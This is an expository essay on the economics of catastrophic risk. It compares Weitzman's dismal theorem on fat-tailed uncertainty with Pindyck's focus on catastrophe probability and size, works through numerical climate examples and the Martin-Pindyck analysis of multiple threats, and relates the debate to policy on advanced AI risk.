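# Tail shape or catastrophe probability as the basis for AI risk policy

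## Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Governments sometimes have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. They usually use cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a policy with the losses it would prevent on average. Economists studying climate change disagree about which feature of the uncertainty should matter most in this analysis. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the shape of the probability distribution can outweigh everything else, because rare extremes dominate the calculation if probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes get worse. Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, answered that policy should depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do, and that the shape alone does little to determine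 the right policy.

The same question arises for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think it could kill much or all of humanity, but there are no past cases to count and no consensus among researchers on the danger, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out. Economists have applied both approaches to AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build artificial general intelligence, cites Weitzman for the view that deep uncertainty about catastrophe calls for aggressive precaution because standard calculations break down. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* still uses a standard calculation, and in most of its scenarios the risk justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce it, even if future generations are given no weight.

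### Tails, utility and willingness to pay

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, such as one in six for each face of a fair die. For a quantity with no obvious ceiling, such as global warming by 2100, the distribution has a tail of increasingly extreme and unlikely values. The tail is thin if probability falls exponentially or faster as values grow more extreme, and fat if it falls more slowly.

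Pindyck compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto (power-law) distribution. He adjusted both to give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 °C of warming.

| Chance of warming of at least | 3 °C | 4.5 °C | 6 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (thin tail) | 22.3% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| Pareto (fat tail) | 16.1% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.1% | 1.7% |

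Under the exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, each further degree of warming multiplies the chance by about 0.61, so the chance soon becomes negligible. Under the Pareto distribution, which is fat-tailed, the chance drops by about 60% each time 1 + T doubles, where T is the warming in degrees. The exponential distribution gives the higher probability at 3 °C, but at 20 °C the Pareto distribution gives a probability almost 400 times as high. Usage of "fat tail" varies for borderline cases, and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (William Nordhaus, 2010) notes that statisticians have no generally accepted definition of the term.

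Economists describe welfare with a utility function U(C), where C is consumption. They rank risky prospects by expected utility: the utility of each outcome times its probability, added up. Weitzman and Pindyck both worked with the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) form,

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η),

where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common choice, this is simply −1/C. Take a person who faces a coin toss between consuming 0.5 and consuming 1.5. The two utilities are −2 and −0.67, so expected utility is −1.33, which is also the utility of a certain 0.75. The toss yields 1 on average. This person would therefore give up as much as a quarter of average income to be rid of the risk, and that quarter is their willingness to pay.

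Marginal utility is the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption. Under CRRA it equals C^(−η), so with η = 2 a person who loses half of their consumption values the next unit four times as much as before. At a tenth of the original consumption the factor is 100, and at a hundredth it is 10,000. Marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the dismal theorem depends on that property as much as on the fat tail.

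### From a thin tail to a fat one

Weitzman's theorem has two steps, and the first is purely statistical. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption after climate damage, with present consumption set at 1. Suppose Y follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has thin tails. Forecasters know its mean but not its standard deviation, s, which measures the curve's width. They have to estimate s from a finite number of observations, n, which Weitzman likened to the findings of n scientific studies.

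Uncertainty about the width of a bell curve matters most far from the centre. If the standard deviation is 1, the chance of an outcome more than 5 units below the mean is about 3 in 10 million. If there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is actually 2, that chance rises to about 6 in 10,000, roughly 2,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the wider curve.

Two bell curves mixed in this way still have a thin tail, but Weitzman's forecaster cannot rule out any width s and must average over all of them. Bayes' rule weights each width by a prior proportional to s^(−k), where k is the strength of prior knowledge, multiplied by the likelihood of the n observations. The average is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost like a bell curve near the centre but far out falls only as a power law with exponent n + k. More data raise the exponent, but no finite amount makes the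 tail thin. An earlier draft, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman, 2007), explains that this is because the rarer an event is, the less sure anyone can be of its estimated probability.

The bell curve is only the most convenient starting distribution. Antony Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) credits the general version of this step, which covers many others, to a 1999 result by Michael Schwarz. The choice of prior matters more. Weitzman defended the power-law form by arguing that a forecaster who favours no particular scale has to use it. He conceded that a prior which falls faster than any power of 1/s would remove the infinity in the second step. The answer would then be finite, but its size would depend on the prior.

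### From a fat tail to an infinite benefit

The second step brings in welfare. Weitzman asked how much consumption society would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future. The answer is the expected marginal utility of future consumption relative to today's, multiplied by a factor β for impatience:

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy,

where f is the probability density of Y. As y falls, consumption collapses towards zero and the term e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. A normal density shrinks faster than that, so the integral is finite. A Student-t density shrinks only as a power of y, the exponential term wins, and the integral is infinite. This holds for any positive η and any positive β, so even heavy discounting of the future does not help. John Geweke had pointed out the problem for particular distributions in 2001. Weitzman joined it to Schwarz's result and applied the pair to climate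 policy.

Pindyck's stripped-down model shows the divergence with ordinary algebra. Let warming reduce consumption to C = 1/(1 + T), which means a loss of 91% at 10 °C. With η = 2, marginal utility is then (1 + T)². The Pareto density behind the table above is (4/3)(1 + T)^(−7/3). Multiplying the two and adding up from zero to some warming X gives

∫₀ˣ (1 + T)² · (4/3)(1 + T)^(−7/3) dT = (4/3) ∫₀ˣ (1 + T)^(−1/3) dT = 2[(1 + X)^(2/3) − 1].

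The total is 6 at X = 7, 16 at X = 26 and 198 at X = 999, and it grows without limit as X increases. Under the exponential distribution, the whole integral is 13, and warming below 26 °C accounts for all but 0.002 of it. Warming of 999 °C is physically meaningless, but the first integral is infinite only because it includes temperatures beyond any such limit.

Pindyck argued that if expected marginal utility is infinite, so is the expected gain from any measure that limits warming, and society should sacrifice close to 100% of GDP for even a small reduction in warming. He thought nobody would accept that as policy advice, and he attributed the problem to the lack of an upper limit on marginal utility.

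Even without a ceiling, not every fat tail makes expected marginal utility infinite. In Pindyck's model, it is infinite only when the Pareto exponent α, here 4/3, is no larger than η. With α at 3, the tail is still fat, but expected marginal utility is only 3. Nordhaus made the more general point that divergence depends on both the fatness of the tail and the degree of risk aversion. Weitzman's version avoids this condition because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, and a power law in the logarithm has a far fatter tail than one in temperature.

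Concluding from an infinite price that society should spend everything also requires an extra assumption. The theorem's price is for the first, tiny unit that society moves into the future. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, showed that where Weitzman's measure applies, the best amount to spend is finite. Once society has set aside a guaranteed reserve, future consumption cannot fall below it, so marginal utility is finite.

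Millner accepted the mathematics and doubted the reserve. Cutting emissions does not guarantee anyone a fixed amount of consumption two centuries from now; it only changes the odds. In his model the density of temperature falls as T^(−g) and damage grows as T^γ, and the welfare integral is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

He took g = 2 from a well-known theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) and γ = 2 from Nordhaus's climate-economy model. With those values, the integral diverges for any η above 1.5. If it diverges regardless of how much society spends on abatement, no spending short of everything is enough. But if enough abatement thins the tail, the best level of spending is high but finite. The extreme conclusion therefore depends on how abatement affects the tail, which the original theorem leaves out.

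### What Weitzman concluded

Weitzman said that he did not recommend spending all income on the climate. He removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He tied this minimum to a parameter λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life. That is the money value that governments put on preventing one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. For an individual, λ is roughly 100 times annual consumption. For civilisation as a whole, Weitzman supposed it was much larger, but did not claim to know by how much. The formal theorem is that E[M] grows without limit as λ does.

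A numerical example in the paper shows how much the result depends on this parameter. With λ = 1,000 and η = 2, society would give up about 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same formulas give a willingness to pay of 1 − 1/(1 + λp), where p is the probability. This falls to 33% if λ is 100 and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. The example includes only a probability and a loss, with no tail, so the 83% figure does not result from a fat tail.

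Weitzman's practical complaint was that the climate-economy models of the time understated extreme outcomes. Most multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + κT²), a formula that economists had chosen largely out of habit. He thought e^(−κT²) was far better for high temperatures, though he admitted he could not prove it. If both formulas leave 97% of consumption at 2 °C, they still nearly agree at 5 °C. At 20 °C, the first leaves about a quarter of consumption and the second about 5%. With η = 2, marginal utility is then about 17 times today's level under the first formula and about 440 times under the second. No observation can show which formula is right at such temperatures.

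Simulation does not avoid the difficulty. Modellers often run a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, but few runs reach the worst damage, and many modellers cut the tail off beforehand. Weitzman wanted them to follow the tail to losses of 99% of consumption or more, and argued that anyone who left it out should have to explain why it did not matter. He thought the theorem favoured more caution about emissions but admitted that it could not show how much more. Weitzman (2011) later dismissed the infinity as a side show in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

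In the 2009 paper, Weitzman also listed other possible disasters on a scale comparable to climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter), pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. He allowed that each might deserve its own similar analysis. He judged climate change the most worrying but conceded that this might be little more than intuition, and he gave reasons for the comparison with only two of the others.

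Genetically modified crops worried Weitzman less than warming did because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, which gives some prior reason to doubt that an engineered plant would overrun wild ones. In the theorem's terms, k is high. For asteroids, n is high because astronomers know something about orbits and past collisions. He put the chance of warming above 20 °C within two centuries at roughly 1%, a figure he called unbelievably crude. He said this was about 10,000 times the chance of a once-in-100-million-years asteroid impact over the same period, although dividing the two gives a ratio nearer 5,000.

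Weitzman lists runaway computer systems but does not discuss them elsewhere in his argument. By the two measures he applied to crops and asteroids, advanced AI seems closer to climate change, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency and no agreed principle that puts an upper limit on the damage in advance.

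## Pindyck's case for looking at probability and size

Pindyck accepted that there are good reasons to expect fat tails in climate outcomes, but he objected to the dismal theorem's step from a fat tail to an unlimited expected benefit from limiting warming. He thought marginal utility must have a ceiling. If it does, the expected benefit is finite for any tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Knowing only whether a tail is fat or thin therefore gives policymakers little guidance.

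Pindyck also doubted that anyone could establish whether the tail is fat or thin. He knew of no data that would let researchers test one distribution of future warming against another. Theory does not settle the question either. He cited a climate model by Mahadevan and Deutch that produces a thin tail for some parameter values and a fat one for others.

### A ceiling on marginal utility

Pindyck agreed that marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, should become very large as consumption approaches zero, since zero consumption usually means death. But he saw no reason for it to become infinite, as it does under CRRA utility. He suggested that it might level off near the value of a statistical life, or at a large multiple of that value if the catastrophe would also mean the end of future generations. He did not settle on a figure and invited readers to try their own.

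In Pindyck's view, the utility function also has a tail, the part that applies at very low consumption. He called the tail of the CRRA utility function "fat" because marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and he considered it just as important as the tail of the probability distribution. Capping marginal utility is enough to make the expected benefit finite, even if the probability distribution doesn't change.

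Weitzman came close to agreeing in 2011. He was then using "fat tail" to describe the distribution of the logarithm of the total welfare loss. That loss combines temperature, damage, risk aversion and discounting, and he wrote that none of these counts alone. By that definition, a ceiling makes every case thin-tailed because it limits the size of the loss. Pindyck compared fat and thin tails in temperature, so part of their disagreement is about which quantity the label describes.

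Any ceiling depends on how much a death counts, and the CRRA function can't determine that. With η above 1, its utility is negative at every level of consumption. If death means zero consumption, one death is an infinite loss. If death means zero utility, dying counts as a gain. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) instead uses the value of a statistical life, which most studies estimate at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, based on choices such as taking a riskier job for higher pay. That makes each death a large but finite loss. Martin and Pindyck warn that the measure covers only small changes in risk, and that people would pay much more to escape certain death. It is therefore weak evidence about where a ceiling should lie in a catastrophe that kills a large share of the population.

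### The two tails under the same ceiling

Pindyck tested the argument on the simple model from the previous section. Consumption is 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming and η is 2, so marginal utility is (1 + T)². He left out economic growth and discounting. Without a ceiling, expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential distribution with rate 1/2 and infinite under the Pareto distribution with exponent 4/3.

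Now suppose that marginal utility stops rising once warming reaches X. Outcomes below X contribute as before, which under the Pareto comes to 2[(1 + X)^(2/3) − 1]. Every outcome above X counts at the same value, (1 + X)². The chance of exceeding X is (1 + X)^(−4/3), so these outcomes together add (1 + X)^(2/3). The total is

E[M] = 3(1 + X)^(2/3) − 2.

The same steps for the exponential give

E[M] = 13 − 4(X + 3)e^(−X/2).

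| Warming at which the ceiling applies | Consumption left | Highest marginal utility | Exponential (thin tail) | Pareto (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 14% | 49 | 11.21 | 8.98 |
| 10 °C | 9% | 121 | 12.65 | 12.84 |
| 15 °C | 6% | 256 | 12.96 | 17.05 |

With the ceiling at 6 °C, the thin tail gives a figure 25% higher than the fat one. The two figures are equal with a ceiling of about 9.7 °C, and at 15 °C the fat tail's figure is about 32% higher. The thin tail can give the higher figure because the exponential puts more probability on moderately severe warming, such as 3 or 4 °C. Once a ceiling limits how much the extremes count, those moderate outcomes make up a larger part of the total.

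Pindyck then changed the exponential's rate from 1/2 to 1/3, which raises average warming from 2 °C to 3 °C, the same average as under the Pareto. With the ceiling at 15 °C, the thin tail now gives 24.23 and the fat tail 17.05. The thin tail gives the higher figure until the ceiling is almost 26 °C, where less than 4% of consumption remains. Pindyck called the change in rate small, but it also raises the chance of warming above 4.5 °C from about 10% to 22%. The example is good evidence that a higher probability of serious warming can outweigh a fatter tail, but it does not show that tail shape is unimportant when that probability is the same under both distributions.

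The range in which the thin tail wins also shrinks under more pessimistic assumptions. Pindyck considered a case where marginal utility triples when warming reaches the ceiling, as it might if people start to die in large numbers. The thin tail then wins only if the ceiling is below about 6 °C. Without that jump, and with η equal to 3, it wins if the ceiling is below about 7.5 °C. He described his results as robust because the thin tail still wins over some range in each case.

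The assumed damage matters far more than the tail when the ceiling is at 10 °C. At that temperature, Pindyck's formula puts the loss at 91% of consumption, while Nordhaus's climate-economy model puts it at 19%. A 19% loss raises marginal utility to only about 1.5 times today's level, so with Nordhaus's damages expected marginal utility would be below about 1.5 under either distribution, compared with nearly 13 with Pindyck's. Weitzman likewise wrote in 2011 that a fat tail in temperature has little practical effect unless damage at high temperatures is much worse than the standard models assume.

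All these figures measure the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption, which is not what cutting emissions provides. The model can also show how much society would pay to prevent warming altogether. With η = 2, utility is −1/C, which here equals −(1 + T), so expected utility depends only on average warming. If society gives up a share w of consumption and has no warming, its utility is −1/(1 − w). Setting the two equal gives

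w = 1 − 1/(1 + average warming).

Willingness to pay is then 67% under the original exponential, which has an average of 2 °C, and 75% under both the Pareto and the exponential with a rate of 1/3, which each have an average of 3 °C. These percentages are very large because the damage formula is so harsh, but they are finite without any ceiling, and willingness to pay is the same for the fat and thin tails with the same average.

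That result supports Pindyck's conclusion in a different way, but only for moderate risk aversion. When η is 7/3 or higher, expected utility under the Pareto is minus infinity, which is consistent with Millner's condition. With η = 3, society would pay 72% under the original exponential and, unless there is a ceiling, everything it has under the Pareto.

### How much depends on the ceiling

Weitzman replied that a ceiling makes infinite willingness to pay finite, but that nobody can estimate the finite figure precisely. Economists can cap marginal utility, cut off the distribution or set a minimum level of consumption. In each case, he argued, the result depends heavily on details for which there is little evidence.

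In Pindyck's model, the result under a fat-tailed Pareto distribution depends mostly on where marginal utility stops rising. If it rises until consumption has fallen to 1% of today's level, expected marginal utility is about 63. If it rises until consumption has fallen to 0.1%, the figure is 298. Under the original exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the figure is 13 in both cases, and the choice of a ceiling above 10 °C changes it by less than 3%. The shape of the tail therefore still matters when a ceiling keeps expected marginal utility finite, because it determines how much uncertainty about the ceiling can change the result.

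Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who gives equal odds to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because its consequences are so much worse. In Pindyck's model, this policymaker would average the two figures. With the ceiling at 10 °C, the average is 12.7 and Weitzman's asymmetry almost disappears. With a higher ceiling, where marginal utility rises until consumption is at 1%, the asymmetry is real, and the average is about 38, nearly three times the thin-tailed figure.

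Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, reviewed the research on such limits and concluded that Pindyck's approach remains sensitive to the ceiling he assumed. Other limits give a wide range of answers:

- Costello and colleagues put a maximum on temperature. Willingness to pay to eliminate all damage stayed between 3% and 5% of consumption for any maximum from 20 °C to 50 °C. However, they assumed that warming of 11 °C would cost only 20% of GDP.
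- Newbold and Daigneault put a minimum on consumption. With a minimum of 0.5% of today's level, society should pay 10% of consumption a year to prevent all warming. With a minimum of one ten-millionth, it should pay 99%.
- Millner replaced CRRA with a utility function whose marginal utility levels off smoothly. Willingness to pay changes little once the parameter that controls this is above 1. Some estimates of that parameter are far above 1 and others are negative.

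Conte and Kelly suggest that the exact figure may not matter much for the climate. In a 2017 version of Nordhaus's model, eliminating carbon emissions costs 7.4% of world GDP, so society should eliminate them whether it is willing to pay 10% or 99%. A minimum consumption of 0.5% therefore leads to essentially the same policy as the dismal theorem. This weakens Weitzman's complaint about imprecision, but it also makes Pindyck's finite numbers less reassuring, since a finite willingness to pay can still justify the most stringent policy available. The reasoning works only if a complete solution exists and its cost can be estimated.

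### Acting without a utility function

Pindyck thought that policymakers could skip much of this analysis. He wrote that if there is a significant probability of warming above 10 °C, and people broadly agree that such warming would be catastrophic, society should act quickly, whether the probability comes from a fat-tailed or a thin-tailed distribution. More generally, he thought society should do something about any near-existential threat that is "not totally improbable" and that it can avert or reduce.

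This rule is easier to apply than the dismal theorem, but it doesn't say how large the response should be. "Not totally improbable" doesn't specify a probability, and doing something could mean spending 0.1% of GDP or 10%. Pindyck compared climate policy to buying insurance. Whether insurance is worth buying depends on its price, how likely and how bad the loss is, and how much the insurance reduces the risk. He acknowledged that both the probability and the impact are hard to determine.

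Weitzman made a rough calculation of this kind in 2011. He valued a statistical life at about 200 years of average American income. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10 °C at about one in 20 if greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If such warming amounts to the death of humanity, multiplying the two figures gives a willingness to pay of about ten years' income per person. The long delay before such warming would lower the figure, and the loss of the whole species rather than one person would raise it. Weitzman considered the result extremely fragile and gave it mainly to show how hard it is to set an upper limit. The calculation uses only a probability and a loss, as Pindyck recommended, but Weitzman took the probability from a Pareto distribution.

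Pindyck accepted that tail shape matters if policymakers care only about extreme outcomes. A fat tail makes those outcomes more likely, so it calls for a much stronger response. In his two distributions, the chance of warming above 10 °C was 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. He held that a fat tail no longer calls for a much stronger response when policymakers weigh all outcomes and the harm has a limit. But his simple rule is about extreme outcomes, so it applies in the situation where he accepted that tail shape matters.

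Pindyck (2012), in *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, fitted distributions for warming and its economic impact to published studies, and assumed that warming slows economic growth permanently. He then calculated how much consumption society would give up to keep warming below a chosen limit. The result was generally less than 2%, even for strict limits, unless he assumed extreme parameter values or shifted the temperature distribution substantially. He took this as support for moderate cuts in emissions. He used displaced gamma distributions, which are thin-tailed, and did not test statistically whether that was the right choice. His estimate therefore does not show what a fat-tailed fit to the same studies would give.

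### Several catastrophes, one budget

Even if the probabilities are known, a large willingness to pay to avoid a climate catastrophe is not enough to determine policy, because society faces other threats too. Pindyck mentioned nuclear and biological terrorism, a highly contagious virus and environmental disasters unrelated to greenhouse gases. If there were twelve potential catastrophes and society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of them, avoiding them all would take 120% of GDP, which is impossible.

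Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, worked out how such figures combine. In their model, consumption grows steadily until a catastrophe strikes. Each type of catastrophe arrives at random with a known average frequency, can happen more than once, and permanently removes a random share of consumption every time. Willingness to pay is the share of consumption that society would give up for ever to eliminate a threat. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the figures for single catastrophes, the figure W for the whole group satisfies

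(1 − W)^(1−η) − 1 = [(1 − w₁)^(1−η) − 1] + [(1 − w₂)^(1−η) − 1] + …

With η = 2, a catastrophe worth 10% contributes 1/0.9 − 1, or 0.111. Twelve such catastrophes contribute 1.333, so 1/(1 − W) is 2.333 and W is about 57%. With η = 3, W falls to 49%. W is less than the sum of the twelve separate values, 120%, because each sacrifice leaves people poorer, which makes the next one hurt more.

In this formula, the 10% is what society would pay to remove one threat while the other eleven remain. If that threat were the only one, removing it would be worth 4.8%. Pindyck's original example was more extreme, since he supposed that removing each catastrophe would be worth 10% when considered alone. The 2015 model has no solution for twelve threats of that size, because with η = 2 the stand-alone figures add up, and ten such threats are enough to push expected welfare to minus infinity.

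In the later paper, Martin and Pindyck found that the value of removing a single threat rises when other threats are present, as long as η is above 1. The other threats make people poorer on average in the future, and poorer people value what they have left more highly. This finding revised a prediction from the earlier paper, in which Pindyck had expected the willingness to pay for climate policy to fall once people took other catastrophes into account, unless there were only a few.

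They illustrate this with two catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption at a future date, and with η = 2. Society would pay 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one of them if it were the only threat. It would pay 40% to prevent one if the other were still going to happen, and 60% to prevent both. Suppose preventing each one costs 35%. Preventing either one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since it is worth 40%. But once society has paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than the cost, so the best policy is to prevent exactly one.

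For longer lists, Martin and Pindyck derived a rule for choosing which catastrophes to avert. Let τ be the cost of averting a catastrophe as a share of consumption, and define

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

B measures the benefit of averting a catastrophe in terms of utility, and K measures the cost. Society should avert the group of catastrophes that maximizes the ratio of (1 + the sum of the Bs) to the product of the (1 + K)s. Benefits add up while costs multiply, so each project makes the next one harder to justify.

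Suppose η = 2 and averting each of the twelve catastrophes is worth 10% of consumption and costs 8%. An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve averting all twelve, but under Martin and Pindyck's rule, society should avert only three. Averting all twelve would cost 63% of consumption for a benefit worth 57%, which is worse than doing nothing.

Starting with the most serious threat does not always work either. In one of their examples, averting the largest catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting either of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. Society should choose the largest if it could avert only one, but if it can avert several, it does best by averting the two smaller ones and accepting the risk of the largest.

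Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven actual threats, using numbers they describe as rough and partly speculative. The last two columns of the table give the willingness to pay to eliminate each threat while the others remain.

| Threat | Expected events per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
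| Mega-virus | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3.0% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| All seven together | | | | 33.9% | 44.2% |

With η = 2, the values of eliminating each threat separately add up to 46%, while eliminating all seven together is worth 34%. Averting each threat is worth more than it costs, but the best policy averts only five and leaves out climate change and earthquakes. With η = 4, the best policy averts only the climate catastrophe, the virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. Advanced AI is not one of the seven, and forecasters disagree widely about its share of total catastrophic risk.

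Climate change and bioterrorism show why multiplying probability by size is not enough. In this table, bioterrorism destroys more consumption per century on average because it is ten times as frequent. Yet eliminating one threat is worth almost as much as eliminating the other when η = 2, and eliminating the climate catastrophe is worth more than twice as much when η = 4. High risk aversion gives extra weight to rare, severe losses. Martin and Pindyck regard η as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value.

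The losses in the table also include deaths. Martin and Pindyck estimated that the death of a given share of the population is at least as bad as everyone losing five times that share of their consumption. This assumes that a statistical life is worth six times lifetime consumption. Counting deaths matters most for pandemics. The 1918–1919 influenza killed about 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but barely changed survivors' consumption. In their 2019 paper, Martin and Pindyck estimated that society would give up more than 10% of consumption to avert future pandemics. A good part of that figure comes from the background risk of economic disasters.

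None of these calculations uses the ceiling on marginal utility that Pindyck proposed in 2011. The 2015 model uses the ordinary CRRA function and keeps expected utility finite by restricting the losses. When the model is applied to the seven threats, the drop in the logarithm of consumption follows an exponential distribution with rate β, which is thin-tailed by the usual definition. Expected utility is still minus infinity unless β is greater than η − 1 for every threat. Martin and Pindyck describe this as a requirement that catastrophes not be too fat-tailed. They set β at 4 for the climate catastrophe, so their method gives no answer once η reaches 5.

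## How far catastrophe probability depends on tail shape

Pindyck advises judging a threat by its probability and its size, which requires someone to estimate the probability. Analysts can count past cases if an outcome has happened often, but if it has never happened, they usually fit a curve to milder outcomes and extend it. The extended part is the tail. The main objection to Pindyck is that analysts then derive the probability of catastrophe from the tail they assumed, so they cannot estimate that probability without considering the tail.

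### Curves that agree where there is evidence

Pindyck's two distributions give nearly the same probability at 4.5 °C of warming, but the probability of warming above 10 °C is 0.7% under the exponential and 4.1% under the Pareto. Pindyck asked whether the true probability was below 1% or above 4%, and could answer only that it is above 4% if warming follows the Pareto.

In 2011, Weitzman compared a fat-tailed Pareto distribution for climate sensitivity (the warming from doubled carbon dioxide) with a thin-tailed normal one. He set both to give a 50% chance of at least 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C. The exponential curve in the middle row is also thin-tailed and gives the same two probabilities, but Weitzman did not use it.

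| Chance of climate sensitivity of at least | 3 °C | 4.5 °C | 6 °C | 10 °C | 12 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (fat tail) | 50% | 15% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Exponential (thin tail) | 50% | 15% | 4.5% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Normal (thin tail) | 50% | 15% | 2% | 7 in 10 million | 3 in 10 billion |

Above 10 °C, the Pareto gives a probability 20,000 times as high as the normal does. Weitzman described extending any such curve beyond 4.5 °C as little more than conjecture. He noted that the typical published study gave a 5% probability of exceeding 6.4 °C. The Pareto gives about 5% there and the normal about 1%, which is some evidence against the normal. But he also thought that estimates this far into the tail depend heavily on researchers' prior beliefs.

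The exponential and normal distributions are both thin-tailed, but their probabilities of warming above 10 °C differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The exponential and the Pareto, which is fat-tailed, differ by a factor of only about 8. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends greatly on how fast the tail falls, as the objection holds, but Pindyck was right that the label "fat" or "thin" captures only a small part of that.

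The assumed curve also matters less when the threshold is closer to what scientists already expect. Weitzman used his two curves to calculate the chances of eventual warming at different greenhouse gas concentrations, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Concentration (ppm) | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median eventual warming | 2.5 °C | 3.3 °C | 4.0 °C | 4.5 °C | 5.1 °C |
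| Above 5 °C, Pareto | 6.5% | 15% | 25% | 38% | 52% |
| Above 5 °C, normal | 2.0% | 14% | 29% | 42% | 51% |
| Above 10 °C, Pareto | 0.83% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Above 10 °C, normal | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.64% | 2.1% |

At 900 ppm, the two curves' probabilities of passing 10 °C differ by only a factor of three. For a threshold of 5 °C, the curves nearly agree from 600 ppm upwards. AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than warming in either case, because forecasters have no agreed equivalent of the 3 °C and 4.5 °C estimates to draw a curve through.

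### Not knowing how fast the tail falls

Assuming a thin tail may not avoid the problem. Weitzman (2012), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, showed that if an analyst is unsure how fast the tail falls, averaging over the possible rates produces a tail that gets fatter, relative to a typical curve, the further out one looks.

Weitzman used a survey in which 14 climate scientists each gave the levels of climate sensitivity that they thought the true value had a 25% and a 5% chance of exceeding. The gap between the two levels, over which the chance falls to a fifth, ranged from 0.6 °C for one expert to 4 °C for another. He assumed that each expert's chance kept falling by the same proportion per degree above 4.5 °C, which makes every individual curve exponential.

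Suppose climate sensitivity is known to exceed 4.5 °C. Under the steepest of the experts' curves, the chance that it also exceeds 10 °C is about 4 in 10 million. Under the flattest, it is 11%. An analyst who gives the two curves equal weight gets about 5.5%, essentially all of it from the flatter curve.

For the whole group, Weitzman modelled the rates of decline with a gamma distribution. The chance of exceeding a sensitivity S, given that it exceeds 4.5 °C, is then

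[1 + 0.1984(S − 4.5)]^(−5.497),

which falls as a power law. An exponential curve with the average rate gives e^(−1.0908(S − 4.5)) instead. At 6 °C, the two are close, at 23% and 19%. At 10 °C they give 1.7% and 0.25%, and at 12 °C, 0.66% and 0.03%. A direct average of the 14 curves gives 1.8% at 10 °C, and two of the experts account for nearly three quarters of it.

Weitzman called the example crude, and no expert had endorsed a constant rate of decline. The averaging effect does not depend on those details, and it makes the objection harder to answer. But it does not show that policymakers need a fat tail. A single exponential curve also gives a 1.7% chance at 10 °C if the chance falls to a fifth every 2.2 °C instead of every 1.5 °C. If 10 °C is the threshold that matters, policymakers learn the same thing from this curve as from the averaged one.

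### Attempts to measure the tail

Nordhaus thought scientists could do better than extrapolate from a curve, and he criticised how Weitzman had estimated in 2009 a 5% chance of warming above 10 °C and a 1% chance of warming above 20 °C. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies, then roughly doubled the result to allow for further feedbacks. Nordhaus argued that if studies are at least partly independent, together they contain more information than any one of them alone. For example, averaging the upper limits from a sample of 10 and a sample of 10,000 gives a limit more than ten times too high. He also saw no empirical basis for the doubling.

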